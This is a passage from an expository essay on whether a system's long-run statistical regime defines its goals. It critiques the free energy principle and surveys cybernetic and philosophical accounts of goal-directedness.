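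Even when π is a deliberate target, it may not capture what the engineer wants, which is usually an accurate estimate from a run of limited length. Over 10,000 steps, the share of time at C has a standard deviation of about 0.40 percentage points for the spinner, 0.32 for the three-state chain, 0.31 for the circulating chain, and 0.22 with the strongest possible circulation. Sun and colleagues prove that adding circulation to a chain without it never makes its long-run estimates less precise and makes some more precise. In one of their simulations, a chain without circulation on a ring of 128 states reached only a fifth of the ring in 1,000 steps, but with circulation added, it spread over the whole ring. This gives an engineer good reason to prefer the chain with circulation, but that reason can't be read off π.

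### Frequency and ease of access

A fly that wanders at random through two rooms, one of which has 90% of the floor, spends 90% of its time in that room. If time spent were a sign of preference, the fly would seem to strongly favor the larger room, even though it spends more time there only because the room is larger.

We can write the two influences separately:

$$\pi(x)=\frac{m(x)\,e^{U(x)}}{Z}$$

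Here $m$ is the *reference measure*, the weighting of states we treat as neutral. The utility is $U$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $m$ is floor area, $U$ is the same in both rooms and the fly is indifferent between them. If $m$ gives each room equal weight, the large room's utility is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats.

The formula doesn't determine $U$ until someone chooses $m$. For any positive $m$, the utility $U=\ln(\pi/m)$ reproduces the regime perfectly, and for any $U$ we can find an $m$ that does so. The three-state chain's regime is therefore compatible with every ranking of its states:

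| Reference weights for A, B, C | Utilities of A, B, C (nats) | Implied ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.41, −0.11, −0.51 | A, B, C |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.47, 0.69, 1.39 | C, B, A |

Giving every state equal weight is still a choice, because the result depends on how we count states. If chalk lines divide the large room into nine equal parts, the fly spends 10% of its time in each part and 10% in the small room, and its supposed preference disappears. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) avoids this difficulty by describing an agent that starts from prior choice probabilities $Q$ and has limited capacity to improve on them. The agent chooses $x$ with probability proportional to $Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}$. Splitting an option into sub-options does not change its total probability, because the option's prior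 probability is divided among them. But $Q$ is an input to the theory, and an observer who sees only the final choices has to supply it.

The factor $\alpha$, which represents the agent's degree of rationality, adds another ambiguity. Ortega and colleagues show that different pairs of utilities and $\alpha$ can produce identical choices. Halving every utility and doubling $\alpha$ leaves behavior unchanged, so we cannot tell whether an agent is pursuing a strong preference carelessly or a weak one carefully.

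Ecologists routinely deal with the fly's problem. In their standard model, described by Florko, Togunov and colleagues (2025) in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations*, an animal's use of a habitat is proportional to the habitat's availability times an exponential selection function. This is the formula above with different names. *Resource Selection by the California Condor* takes the logarithm of use divided by availability, so a score of zero means a bird uses a habitat in proportion to its extent. By this measure, the fly scores zero in both rooms. Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling*, reserve the word "preference" for the selection an animal would show if all habitats were equally available. They also stress that the analyst decides what counts as available,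 and that every conclusion depends on that decision.

The decision can make an animal's preferences appear to change. Suppose an animal spends 90% of its time in sagebrush when sagebrush covers 90% of its range. A fire then reduces the cover to 45%. The animal still spends 90% of its time there, but its selection score rises from 0 to ln 2. *Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use*, a study of sage-grouse after a very large fire, warns about this artifact.

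Researchers who want to infer preferences from movement therefore add an assumption about undirected movement. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) raised roundworms at 20°C and tracked them on plates with a temperature gradient. They assumed that a worm with no preference would keep a roughly steady course, and they attributed departures from that course to the value of the conditions ahead. Under this assumption, well-fed worms favored 20°C and starved worms avoided it. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the inferred desirability of a state differs from how often worms occupy it, and that a different baseline for undirected movement would have been mathematically possible.

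People can spend much of their time in states they value little. Gershman's *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) examines the postulate, common in work on that principle, that an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. Gershman notes that someone born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods, yet the lack still has low utility. He also gives the usual defense that ancestors who spent much time in bad states left fewer descendants, so evolution equipped us to treat such states as improbable. This gives a reason to expect some link between frequency and value in organisms, but it depends on a history of selection, which dice and rocks don't have.

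### Dependence on coordinates

For a continuous quantity, the rule that value equals log density, which Friston and Ao use, also has the defect that the most valued state can depend on the variable used to describe it. Suppose a machine's cycle time $x$, in seconds, has a log-normal long-run distribution with μ = 0 and σ = 1, so $y=\ln x$ follows the standard bell curve. The density of $x$ is highest at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37 seconds, so that should be the machine's most valued cycle time. But the density of $y$ is highest at 0, which corresponds to a cycle time of 1 second.

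The two answers differ because a density measures probability per unit of some scale, and a unit of $\ln x$ covers more seconds at long cycle times than at short ones. Changing scale multiplies the density by $x$:

$$\ln p_y(y)=\ln p_x(x)+\ln x$$

The extra term reverses the comparison. In seconds, a cycle of 0.37 seconds is worth 0.5 nats more than a cycle of 1 second, but on the logarithmic scale it is worth 0.5 nats less. An engineer who recorded cycles per second instead would find the peak at 0.37 cycles per second, so the most valued cycle time would be about 2.7 seconds. If we replaced each cycle time with its percentile, the density would be flat and every cycle time would have the same value.

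The problem comes from turning a density into a value for each state. The invariant distribution itself is sound, since the machine has a cycle time between 0.5 and 2 seconds about 51% of the time on any scale. Changing from seconds to minutes is also harmless, because it adds the same constant to every value.

A reference measure solves this problem as it does the problem of counting rooms. If we define $U$ as $\ln(p/m)$, a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so $U$ stays the same. This is why ecologists can write their models in either map coordinates or environmental variables such as food density, as long as they convert use and availability together. But we still have to choose $m$, and the location of the peak depends on that choice. The peak is at 0.37 if $m$ is uniform in seconds and at 1 if $m$ is uniform in the logarithm.

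### The circularity charge

The remaining complaint is that an observer first derives a utility from what a system typically does, and then reports that the system does well by that utility.

For the three-state chain, set $U=\ln\pi$. Its average utility is −1.030 nats. A chain that stayed at A forever would average −0.693, so by this measure the chain falls short of its own goal, as does any system that divides its time unevenly among several states. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) uses a different score, the *free utility*, which is expected utility plus the uncertainty over outcomes. With $U=\ln\pi$, and with entropy $H(p)$ as the measure of uncertainty, a system that has the long-run distribution $p$ scores

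$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\pi(x)+H(p)=-D(p\|\pi)$$

This score is the negative of the previous section's distance from a process's own regime, so every mixing chain again gets a perfect score in the long run.

In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) says that a system's stationary state defines its range of preferred states, and that the system then looks as if it is bringing itself back to them after a disturbance. The "as if" matters because a stationary state that defines the preferences cannot also be evidence that the system satisfies them.

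Economists had a similar argument about choice. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in revealed preference theory, choice comes first and a preference ordering only represents it formally. In *Rational fools*, Sen objects to what he calls "definitional egoism", in which a person always maximizes their own utility unless they are inconsistent, so that rationality amounts to internal consistency. But behavior can still violate revealed preference theory, as when someone chooses an apple over a pear, then chooses the pear when a plum is also offered. A stationary distribution describes behavior under one fixed set of conditions, so it includes no second choice that could conflict with the first.

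This circularity can hide a bug in the Metropolis sampler. Suppose a programmer leaves out the acceptance test, so that the chain makes every proposed move. It then spends a third of its time in each state. The engineer who asked for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can see that the program is wrong. An observer who derives the utility from the output would conclude that the program values all three states equally and is working perfectly.

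## The free energy principle and the charge that it is empty

Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most developed attempt to derive something like purpose from a system's long-run distribution. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ping Ao define an agent by that distribution. An animal's temperature, for example, stays within certain bounds, and an animal whose temperature leaves them is no longer the same agent, usually because it has died. The *surprise* of a state is the negative logarithm of its long-run probability, so an animal that keeps to its usual states keeps its surprise low. Friston and Ao conclude that minimizing average surprise is enough to explain adaptive behavior.

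Critics call the free energy principle empty because every stationary process visits its probable states more often than its improbable ones. To judge this charge, we need to know what the principle adds to that fact.

### Drift toward probable states

The theory describes a state $x$ that changes continuously, partly through a systematic drift $f(x)$ and partly through random noise. Let $\Gamma$ be half the covariance of the noise, $p$ the stationary density, and $V=\ln p$. Friston and Ao write the drift as

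$$f=(\Gamma+Q)\nabla V$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction where log probability rises fastest, so the term $\Gamma\nabla V$ moves the state toward higher probability. The matrix $Q$ is antisymmetric (each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal), so $Q\nabla V$ is at right angles to the gradient and moves the state around a contour of equal probability, as the circulating chain of the previous section moves around its loop. The equation assumes that $\Gamma$ and $Q$ are the same at every state; otherwise it needs extra terms.

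The drift has to climb because noise spreads things out. Where the density slopes, more probability lies on the uphill side, so noise carries more of it downhill than uphill. The density can stay the same only if the drift carries an equal amount back. Along the drift alone, $V$ therefore never falls:

$$\nabla V\cdot f=\nabla V\cdot\Gamma\nabla V\ge 0$$

Friston and Ao call $V$ the *value* of a state and say that flow determines value. A control engineer starts from a cost function and derives the motion that keeps it low. Here we instead start from the motion, find the density it produces, take the logarithm, and observe that the motion climbs this logarithm.

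The inequality covers only the drift. From a given state, noise also changes $V$, and for constant $\Gamma$ the expected rate of change is

$$\nabla V\cdot\Gamma\nabla V+\nabla\cdot(\Gamma\nabla V)$$

The second term is the contribution of the noise. To average it over the stationary density, we integrate by parts and use $\nabla p=p\nabla V$, assuming that the density vanishes fast enough at the edges of the space:

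$$\int p\,\nabla\cdot(\Gamma\nabla V)\,dx=-\int \nabla p\cdot\Gamma\nabla V\,dx=-\int p\,\nabla V\cdot\Gamma\nabla V\,dx$$

This is exactly minus the average of the first term. Once the process is stationary, its average surprise doesn't change at all.

For the bead on a spring, with return rate $\gamma$ and usual spread $s$, the expected rate of change of the log probability $V$ at position $x$ is $\gamma(x^2/s^2-1)$. At a distance of $2s$ from the center, $V$ rises at an expected rate of $3\gamma$, and at the center it falls at an expected rate of $\gamma$. The bead spends about 68% of its time within $s$ of the center, where we should expect its surprise to grow. The drift always reduces surprise, but we should expect a net reduction only when the bead is more than $s$ from the center.

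Without noise, even the drift stops climbing toward more probable states. Friston and Ao show that the equation then describes ordinary Newtonian motion, with potential plus kinetic energy in the role of surprise, so the surprise of a frictionless pendulum stays constant. If we add noise to the pendulum's velocity and keep the same stationary density, the climbing term reappears as friction. The same equation thus covers an orbiting planet, a bead in water and an animal.

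Friston and Ao also assume that an agent's actions minimize the entropy of its long-run distribution, which is a premise with more content. If so, the distribution is narrower than other actions would have made it. But the drift equation doesn't imply this, because it holds for wide distributions as well as narrow ones. For example, loosening the bead's spring raises the entropy of its position, and the drift still climbs the new log density.

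### From a boundary to apparent inference

Friston and Ao separate an agent from its environment by a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make a system's inside and outside statistically independent. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) makes a general argument about ergodic systems with such a boundary. The blanket consists of *sensory* states, which the inside does not influence, and *active* states, which the outside does not influence. A cell's surface may be a Markov blanket. Friston says a candle flame cannot have one, because the flux of gas molecules from its surface destroys any pattern there almost at once.

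Friston's lemma is that any such system "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity". The argument begins with the drift equation. The drift of the internal and active states doesn't depend directly on the external states, but it still climbs the log density of the internal and blanket states together. Friston then supposes that each internal state $\lambda$ encodes a distribution $q$ over the external states $\psi$, as if it were a belief about them, and defines the free energy as

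$$F=-\ln p(s,a,\lambda)+D\big(q(\psi|\lambda)\,\|\,p(\psi|s,a,\lambda)\big)$$

where $s$ and $a$ are the sensory and active states. The first term is surprise. The second is the relative entropy of the supposed belief with respect to the actual distribution of external states, given everything on the near side of the boundary. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Statisticians minimize free energy because computing surprise directly often means summing over every possible external cause. If the belief is exactly right, the second term is zero, and a drift that reduces surprise also reduces free energy. The internal states then look as if they are inferring what lies outside, and the active states as if they are acting on the inference.

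An earlier argument for the principle was that living systems must minimize free energy because a system that failed to do so would disperse and so could not exist. Friston calls this "somewhat tautological" and argues instead that any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy. The reversal makes the logic clearer, but it gives up the earlier attempt to explain survival. The new argument assumes a lasting regime and describes it as minimizing free energy, so the description can't also explain why the regime lasts.

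### The primordial soup

Friston tested the idea on a simulated soup of 128 subsystems, loosely modeled on large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that followed the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Subsystems within one unit of distance influenced one another. They repelled each other strongly at short range, and those with similar electrochemical states also attracted each other, but less strongly. Friction slowed them, and an external force pulled them all toward the center. A randomly chosen third could not influence their neighbors' electrochemical states. With some settings the soup behaved like a gas or a crystal, or never settled down, but with most it approached a steady regime after about 1,000 seconds.

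To find a blanket, Friston recorded which subsystems had interacted during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. He took the eight most interconnected ones as the inside and computed their blanket from the pattern of connections. The inside formed a small cluster with the blanket around it. All the subsystems that could not influence others had ended up at the edge of the soup. But the method computes a blanket for any set of subsystems, so it was almost certain to find one unless the blanket included every other subsystem.

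Next Friston asked whether the internal states carried information about the external ones. He used patterns in the internal electrochemical states to predict the movements of 82 external subsystems, then repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the real predictions were better than the best reversed one. Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 0.0005. The best-predicted subsystem was the farthest from the internal ones. This is good evidence of a statistical link, but Friston notes that the internal states might be causing the external movements instead of predicting them. He compares the effect to pendulum clocks that synchronize through the beam they hang from.

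In the last test, Friston lesioned the cluster by stopping its active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbors' electrochemical states, leaving the mechanical forces in place. Over the next 512 seconds, the intact cluster kept its shape, but each lesioned version fell apart. When the lesion was internal, the internal subsystems drifted out through the blanket. Because these results depend on an intervention, we couldn't have read them off the soup's stationary distribution. But Friston had made attraction depend on agreement between electrochemical states, and the lesions disrupted the exchanges that maintain that agreement, so the cluster fell apart much as a salt crystal would if we could switch off the attraction between its ions.

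Friston notes that there are probably uncountably many Markov blankets in the universe, and asks whether lifelike behavior is therefore everywhere. He conjectures that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, but acknowledges that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He adds that living systems also move around within their limited range of states. Low entropy combined with movement is a reasonable description of an animal, but neither condition appears in the lemma.

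### Pendulums and organisms

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) address this charge with the example of two pendulums hanging from a movable beam. The pendulums affect each other only through the beam, which Kirchhoff and colleagues treat as a Markov blanket, and after a while they synchronize. The position of one then carries information about the position of the other, so each pendulum in a sense infers the other's state. The pendulums meet the definition of active inference, Friston's term for perceiving and acting in ways that reduce free energy. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that if autonomy required only this, the theory would be too broad to explain autonomy.

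They answer by calling what the pendulums do *mere* active inference and reserving *adaptive* active inference for systems that can change how they relate to their surroundings. An adaptive system's model has *temporal depth*, meaning that it represents the future consequences of different actions, and the system selects the action with the lowest expected free energy. An animal that cannot swim keeps away from a riverbank because its model connects going over the edge with a state that animals like it don't occupy. A pendulum has no alternative actions to compare, but they suggest that an adaptive one would jump from beam to beam in search of other pendulums to synchronize with.

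This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the lemma. The lemma assumes ergodicity and a blanket, and the authors say the pendulums have a blanket and perform active inference. The animal differs from the pendulums in its internal organization, because something inside it represents outcomes that haven't happened and affects what it does. We could state that condition without mentioning free energy, and it would exclude the pendulums just as well.

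Kirchhoff and colleagues offer one argument that might tie the distinction more closely to the theory. They say that a pendulum's motion is a Markov chain, so its here-and-now "enslaves" it, while an organism has dependencies over many time scales. But whether a process is a Markov chain depends on what we include in its state. An animal's memories are part of its present physical condition, and once the state includes them, the next state depends only on the present one. The lemma's own equations describe every system this way, including organisms, so being a Markov chain cannot distinguish a pendulum from an organism.

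We also can't infer temporal depth from the long-run distribution. Suppose one robot predicts the result of each move before choosing, and another looks up its moves in a table copied from the first. In the same surroundings, their movements have the same distribution. Kirchhoff and colleagues come close to this point when they say that the ultimate aim of adaptive inference is to become like one of the synchronized pendulums, in a world so predictable that nothing remains to decide. Their example is the sea squirt, which digests its own brain once it has attached to a suitable spot. An organism that fully achieved this aim would be hard to tell from a pendulum by its stationary behavior.

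### Whether the lemma is true

Other critics asked whether the principle applies even where its conditions seem to hold. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston and his co-authors had used two definitions of a Markov blanket, neither of which implies the other. One requires that the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and the other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present state.

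One of the counterexamples has four variables, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. Every permitted influence between them has a strength of −2/3, and the internal and external variables don't directly influence each other. Given the exact values of the sensory and active variables, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15. This is because past influences have passed through the blanket, and its present state doesn't record them all. For the same reason, even if two pendulums touch only through their beam, the beam may not be a blanket in the statistical sense.

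The lemma fails even when a system meets both conditions. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems in which the drift does not descend the free energy of any belief that depends only on the internal states. In other systems such a belief exists but may be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Friston had reasoned that the gradient of the relative entropy must vanish, so the relative entropy is at its minimum and the belief is correct. But a gradient that vanishes everywhere implies only that the relative entropy is constant as the internal and active states change, and that constant can be any size.

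The lemma becomes true if we let the belief $q$ depend on the blanket states as well, but Biehl and colleagues point out that it is then trivially true, because we can set $q$ equal to the correct distribution. On their analysis, the version that makes a substantive claim about internal states is false.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply to an early version of the critique. They accept that the two blanket conditions are independent and restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both. They argue that such systems lack certain kinds of circulation across the boundary. They also accept that the belief can be far from the correct distribution, but say that the distance doesn't matter as long as it is roughly constant, because the drift depends only on slopes. They concede that nothing guarantees a roughly constant distance.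 If we instead stipulate that the belief is correct, the inference is exact, but we can't specify how the internal states encode the belief.

Their version also assigns beliefs to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the internal state at any moment. The interpretation as inference therefore holds only on average. Neuroscientists similarly average many recordings to find the brain's typical response to a sound. Biehl and colleagues object that this average depends only on the blanket state. If the blanket state already determines the belief, it is unclear in what sense the internal state holds it.

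The reply also connects with the regime definition when Friston and colleagues say that the steady state can be used to describe a system's behavior in terms of risk, relative to "the goal states encoded by the steady-state density". A weighted die has a steady-state distribution too, and only the requirement of a blanket would keep it from having goal states. Whether the account is trivial therefore depends largely on how many things have a blanket.

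### Linear systems and average motion

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how often the conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, where every influence is linear and weak. If the inside and outside don't influence each other directly, a blanket exists to a first approximation. At the next level of precision it generally disappears, unless particular influences happen to cancel, but the remaining correlation between inside and outside can be small. By their formula, it is only about 0.005 when the sensory and active variables each influence both the inside and the outside with a strength of 0.1.

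The ban on circulation is harder to satisfy. In its strictest form, it requires each part of the system to influence its neighbor as strongly as the neighbor influences it. It also removes the direct links from active states to the outside and from sensory states to the inside. Aguilera and colleagues regard such symmetry as very unusual in living things, which exchange matter and energy asymmetrically with their surroundings.

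Aguilera and colleagues also object to the theory's use of averages. For each blanket state, the theory describes the average drift of the external or internal states. They compared this with how the most likely state changes and found that the two can differ completely. Suppose an external variable $y$ drifts at the rate $-y+3b$ and a blanket variable $b$ drifts at the rate $-b-y$, with independent noise of equal strength in each. Without the noise, the pair spirals in toward zero. But when $b$ is 0.3, the average value of $y$ is 0.1 and its average drift is $-0.1+0.9=0.8$, so someone who knew only these conditional averages would wrongly conclude that the system was moving away from zero.

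In simulations with coupling strengths of 0.1, a curve that followed the average drift wandered at random while the true value did not. Reducing the noise to a thousandth didn't help, because small errors accumulated. Aguilera and colleagues compare the theory's claim to saying that organisms maximize evolutionary fitness on average. That might be true of a population, but it would be little help in predicting what a particular animal does next, which depends on that animal's history.

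In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept these results but deny that they undermine the principle. They trace the confusion between average drift and the motion of the average to an unfortunate choice of notation in an earlier paper. They also write that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimize free energy or whether we can "merely describe them as such", which matters more for the charge of emptiness.

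This protects the principle from the simulations. But if the principle makes no claim about what a system is really doing, then observing a system with the required steady state and blanket can't distinguish a true application of the principle from a false one.

### Everything or almost nothing

The two groups of critics seem to contradict each other because they are discussing claims of different strength. Kirchhoff and colleagues worry that the principle covers pendulums, while Aguilera and colleagues find that it excludes nearly all of the simplest systems that could satisfy it. We can write the drift of any noisy system with a stationary density as climbing plus circulation. Far fewer systems have an exact blanket and no circulation across it, and fewer still have internal states that follow the free energy gradient from moment to moment. The principle sounds both universal and substantial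 only if we treat the strongest claim as though it applied to every system the weakest one covers.

Attempts to answer one complaint tend to strengthen the other. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived exact conditions under which a lack of direct influence produces a blanket. It always does if there is no circulation between the groups of states. If there is some circulation, certain products of influences have to cancel. Heins and Da Costa argue that they usually will in large systems with local interactions, because most of the influences are zero. For example, if two lists of ten entries each have three nonzero entries in random places, the chance that no nonzero entries share a position is about 29%. If the lists have a thousand entries and still only three nonzero ones each, the chance is about 99%. Real systems may not resemble random lists, and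 Heins and Da Costa leave checking realistic models to future work.

Ramstead (2022) goes further in *One person's modus ponens*, a reply to *The Markov blanket trick* by Vicente Raja and colleagues. As Ramstead summarizes it, their argument is that the principle can describe a system only if the system has a Markov blanket, and some interesting systems have none, so the principle can't describe them. Ramstead accepts the logic but rejects the claim that some interesting systems lack blankets. Citing a proof by Sakthivadivel, Ramstead says that as systems grow larger, the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1. These blankets are "soft", meaning that they may leak a little, and a *blanket index* measures how far a system is from having a perfect one. Ramstead suggests that soft blankets may even help with the candle flame, which Friston had given as an example of something that could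 not have a blanket.

If Ramstead is right, the principle isn't too narrow, but it is again open to the charge of emptiness, because a condition that essentially every large system meets can't be what separates organisms from flames and rocks. It also becomes unclear how much of the argument still holds once the independence requirement is relaxed. The original derivation needs exact independence, and in the systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, average drift was a poor guide to behavior even when coupling was weak and the blankets were nearly perfect.

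### From steady states to paths

All of these versions assume a steady state. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, explain that the theory takes this as an axiom. It usually describes only how a system behaves once it has reached a steady state, not whether it has one or how it gets there. Millidge and colleagues call the steady state a special case, though one with rich behavior, and their physical examples include convection cells in a heated fluid.

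The assumption is stronger than it looks, because the density $p$ covers external states as well as internal ones. An animal that kept its body perfectly stable while the climate steadily warmed would violate it, and so would a growing child, even in a constant environment. These are among the cases where we would most like to speak of a goal, since a system that holds something steady while other things change seems to do more than a die does.

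Ramstead largely accepts that the steady-state version is limited, but says that the principle doesn't assume ergodicity in the usual sense, only that a system has some measurable characteristics to which it tends to return. Ramstead also presents the steady-state formulation as one of several, and mentions models that assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single states. These models are less restrictive, because a path through a changing world can have a probability even if no long-run distribution exists. The drift still determines which paths are likely. If the noise is constant, the most probable path over any short interval is the one that follows the drift exactly.

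With a small change, the triviality objection also applies to paths. Every random process follows its probable paths more often than its improbable ones, so we can say that it minimizes the surprise of its path just as easily as the surprise of its state. The most probable path may also be a poor description of what happens. For the weighted die, the most probable run of 100 throws is 100 sixes, although a typical run contains about 25 sixes. The most probable path for a displaced bead is a smooth return to the center, but a real bead jitters constantly.

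### A principle for building models

A principle that no observation could refute may still be useful. Astronomers couldn't predict much without calculus, even though its rules make no predictions about planets. Friston and colleagues defend the free energy principle similarly when they call the derivation, on its own, "just a theoretical exercise". They say the work becomes more interesting when a modeler specifies in advance how external causes produce sensory states and which states the system should end up in, then solves the equations to build a system that organizes itself that way.

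The technical critics don't rule out this use. Biehl and colleagues say that their results don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy. Aguilera and colleagues describe two families of such models, *predictive coding* and active inference. In predictive coding, the brain sends predictions down to its sensory areas and errors back up. Researchers have used it to explain why perception alternates when each eye sees a different image. They have used active inference to model how people and animals make decisions. Neither family depends entirely on the general principle, though Aguilera and colleagues think both draw a good deal of intellectual and rhetorical support from it.

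Models of this kind can be wrong. A particular account of someone's beliefs and preferences may fit that person's choices badly, or less well than a rival account. A good fit is evidence for the account that fits, but not for the principle, which is equally compatible with the rival.

Models in which the modeler specifies the target before the behavior occurs also avoid the circularity of the regime definition. McGregor and colleagues simulated an agent of this kind, and it missed its intended distribution over a ring of cells.

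## First repair: the system returns after being displaced

An observer of a working system usually isn't told its target in advance. An old suggestion is to disturb the system and see whether it returns to its earlier state. For example, if someone lets cold air into a heated room and then shuts the window, a thermostat brings the temperature back up.

A *state perturbation*, such as chilling the room or turning a die over between throws, moves a system to another state without changing its laws or surroundings. Under the repaired definition, a system has a regime as its goal only if it returns to that regime after such perturbations. Maintaining a regime would then require correcting departures from it.

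### Purpose as the correction of error

The modern form of the idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purposeful behavior as behavior that we can interpret as directed to a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. They admitted that this was vague, and reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error guides the next movement, as when a torpedo steers by signals from its target. They held that a roulette wheel has no purpose, and that a clock has none either, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition. Under the regime definition both have goals, because the wheel's numbers and the clock hand's positions have stable long-run frequencies.

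Negative feedback doesn't guarantee that a displaced system will return. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots by more each time until it misses the light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Their definition depends on what controls the movement, so a system can meet it without reaching its goal.

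Rosenblueth and Wiener later became more permissive. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that in 1950 they seemed happy to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. The weighted wheel works like the weighted die but has more possible outcomes.

Also in 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff proposed *directive correlation*. Roughly, behavior and circumstances are directively correlated with respect to an outcome when the behavior would have differed in the way needed to produce that outcome if the circumstances had differed within some range. A hawk's dive at a rabbit meets this condition if the hawk would have swerved had the rabbit swerved.

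The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed these ideas in 1961 and again in 1977. For Nagel, goal-directed behavior is *plastic*, meaning the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is also *persistent*, meaning the system adjusts to changes that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Nagel's main example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

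Tugby sets out the formal version. Suppose a system is in its goal state $G$, and a change in one of its variables would take it out of $G$ if the other variables stayed the same. Nagel calls such a change a *primary variation*. The system is "directively organized" if the other variables then change so as to keep it in $G$ or bring it back. Some systems can compensate for a wider range of primary variations than others, so directive organization comes in degrees.

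### Marbles, pendulums and independent variables

A marble in a bowl satisfies both of Nagel's conditions. It can reach the bottom from any side, and it returns after a push. A pendulum with friction does the same when gusts of wind disturb it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel conceded that if such cases counted, the term "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and be superfluous. This is the triviality objection, applied to equilibrium states instead of long-run distributions.

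Nagel answered by adding a condition, taken from Sommerhoff, that Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls "somewhat obscure". The variables that control the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same moment as any value of the others. Nagel illustrates this with the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms, because only the coupling links them. For the marble, by contrast, the laws of mechanics alone are supposed to determine the restoring force from the displacement.

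Bedau tests several readings of this condition and finds a problem with each:

| What the condition requires | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | A pendulum on a rubber band passes if the band's length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| Independent restoring forces that work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
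| Displacing forces independent of restoring forces | Most working goal-directed systems fail, because they keep the two in balance |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system's own structure creates | The marble passes, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |

Requiring an indirect causal connection between disturbance and correction doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

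Whether a system meets the independence condition also depends on how we describe it. A pendulum fails if we describe it by its displacement and restoring force, because one fixes the other, but it passes if we describe it by its position and velocity, because any position can occur with any velocity. Two dice thrown together also pass, because any face of one can appear with any face of the other. Requiring independence therefore doesn't block the statistical version of the objection.

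According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel required that the variables have no determinate connection through *known* laws of nature, which makes the condition depend on what scientists know. A system could then lose its goal when scientists discover a new law, even though nothing in the system has changed. Nagel had raised a similar doubt in 1961, in a passage Suppes quotes. He noted that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, so the distinction may not always have an objective basis.

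We could instead go back to negative feedback, which Tugby thinks clearly excludes pendulums and marbles. But recovery alone doesn't reveal feedback. Suppose a rock at 28 degrees cools in still air at 20 degrees, and a room at 28 degrees has a device that removes heat in proportion to the error. With suitable constants, both follow the curve

$$T(t)=20+8e^{-t/2}$$

where $t$ is in hours. Both are at about 24.9 degrees after one hour and 21.1 after four. To find the feedback, we would have to examine the mechanism or interfere with it. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha discusses, also looked to the mechanism, but thought feedback only made a goal-directed process more precise. For Mayr, the essential feature was an evolved program that encodes the endpoint.

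Bedau concludes, more radically, that no condition on a system's dynamics will solve the problem. He argues that the marble has no goal because its motion is of no value to anyone. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it keep its balance, the same motion would be part of a goal-directed system. The example is persuasive about the organ's function, but the goal in it belongs to the animal, and we would still need to know how the animal differs from a larger marble-and-bowl system. Bedau answers that animals and plants have interests of their own, but we couldn't establish that from a record of behavior without a theory of interests.

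### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* gives a version of the recovery requirement that doesn't mention purpose. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a *target configuration set* from any point in a larger *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A configuration covers everything in a closed physical system, including any agent that does the optimizing.

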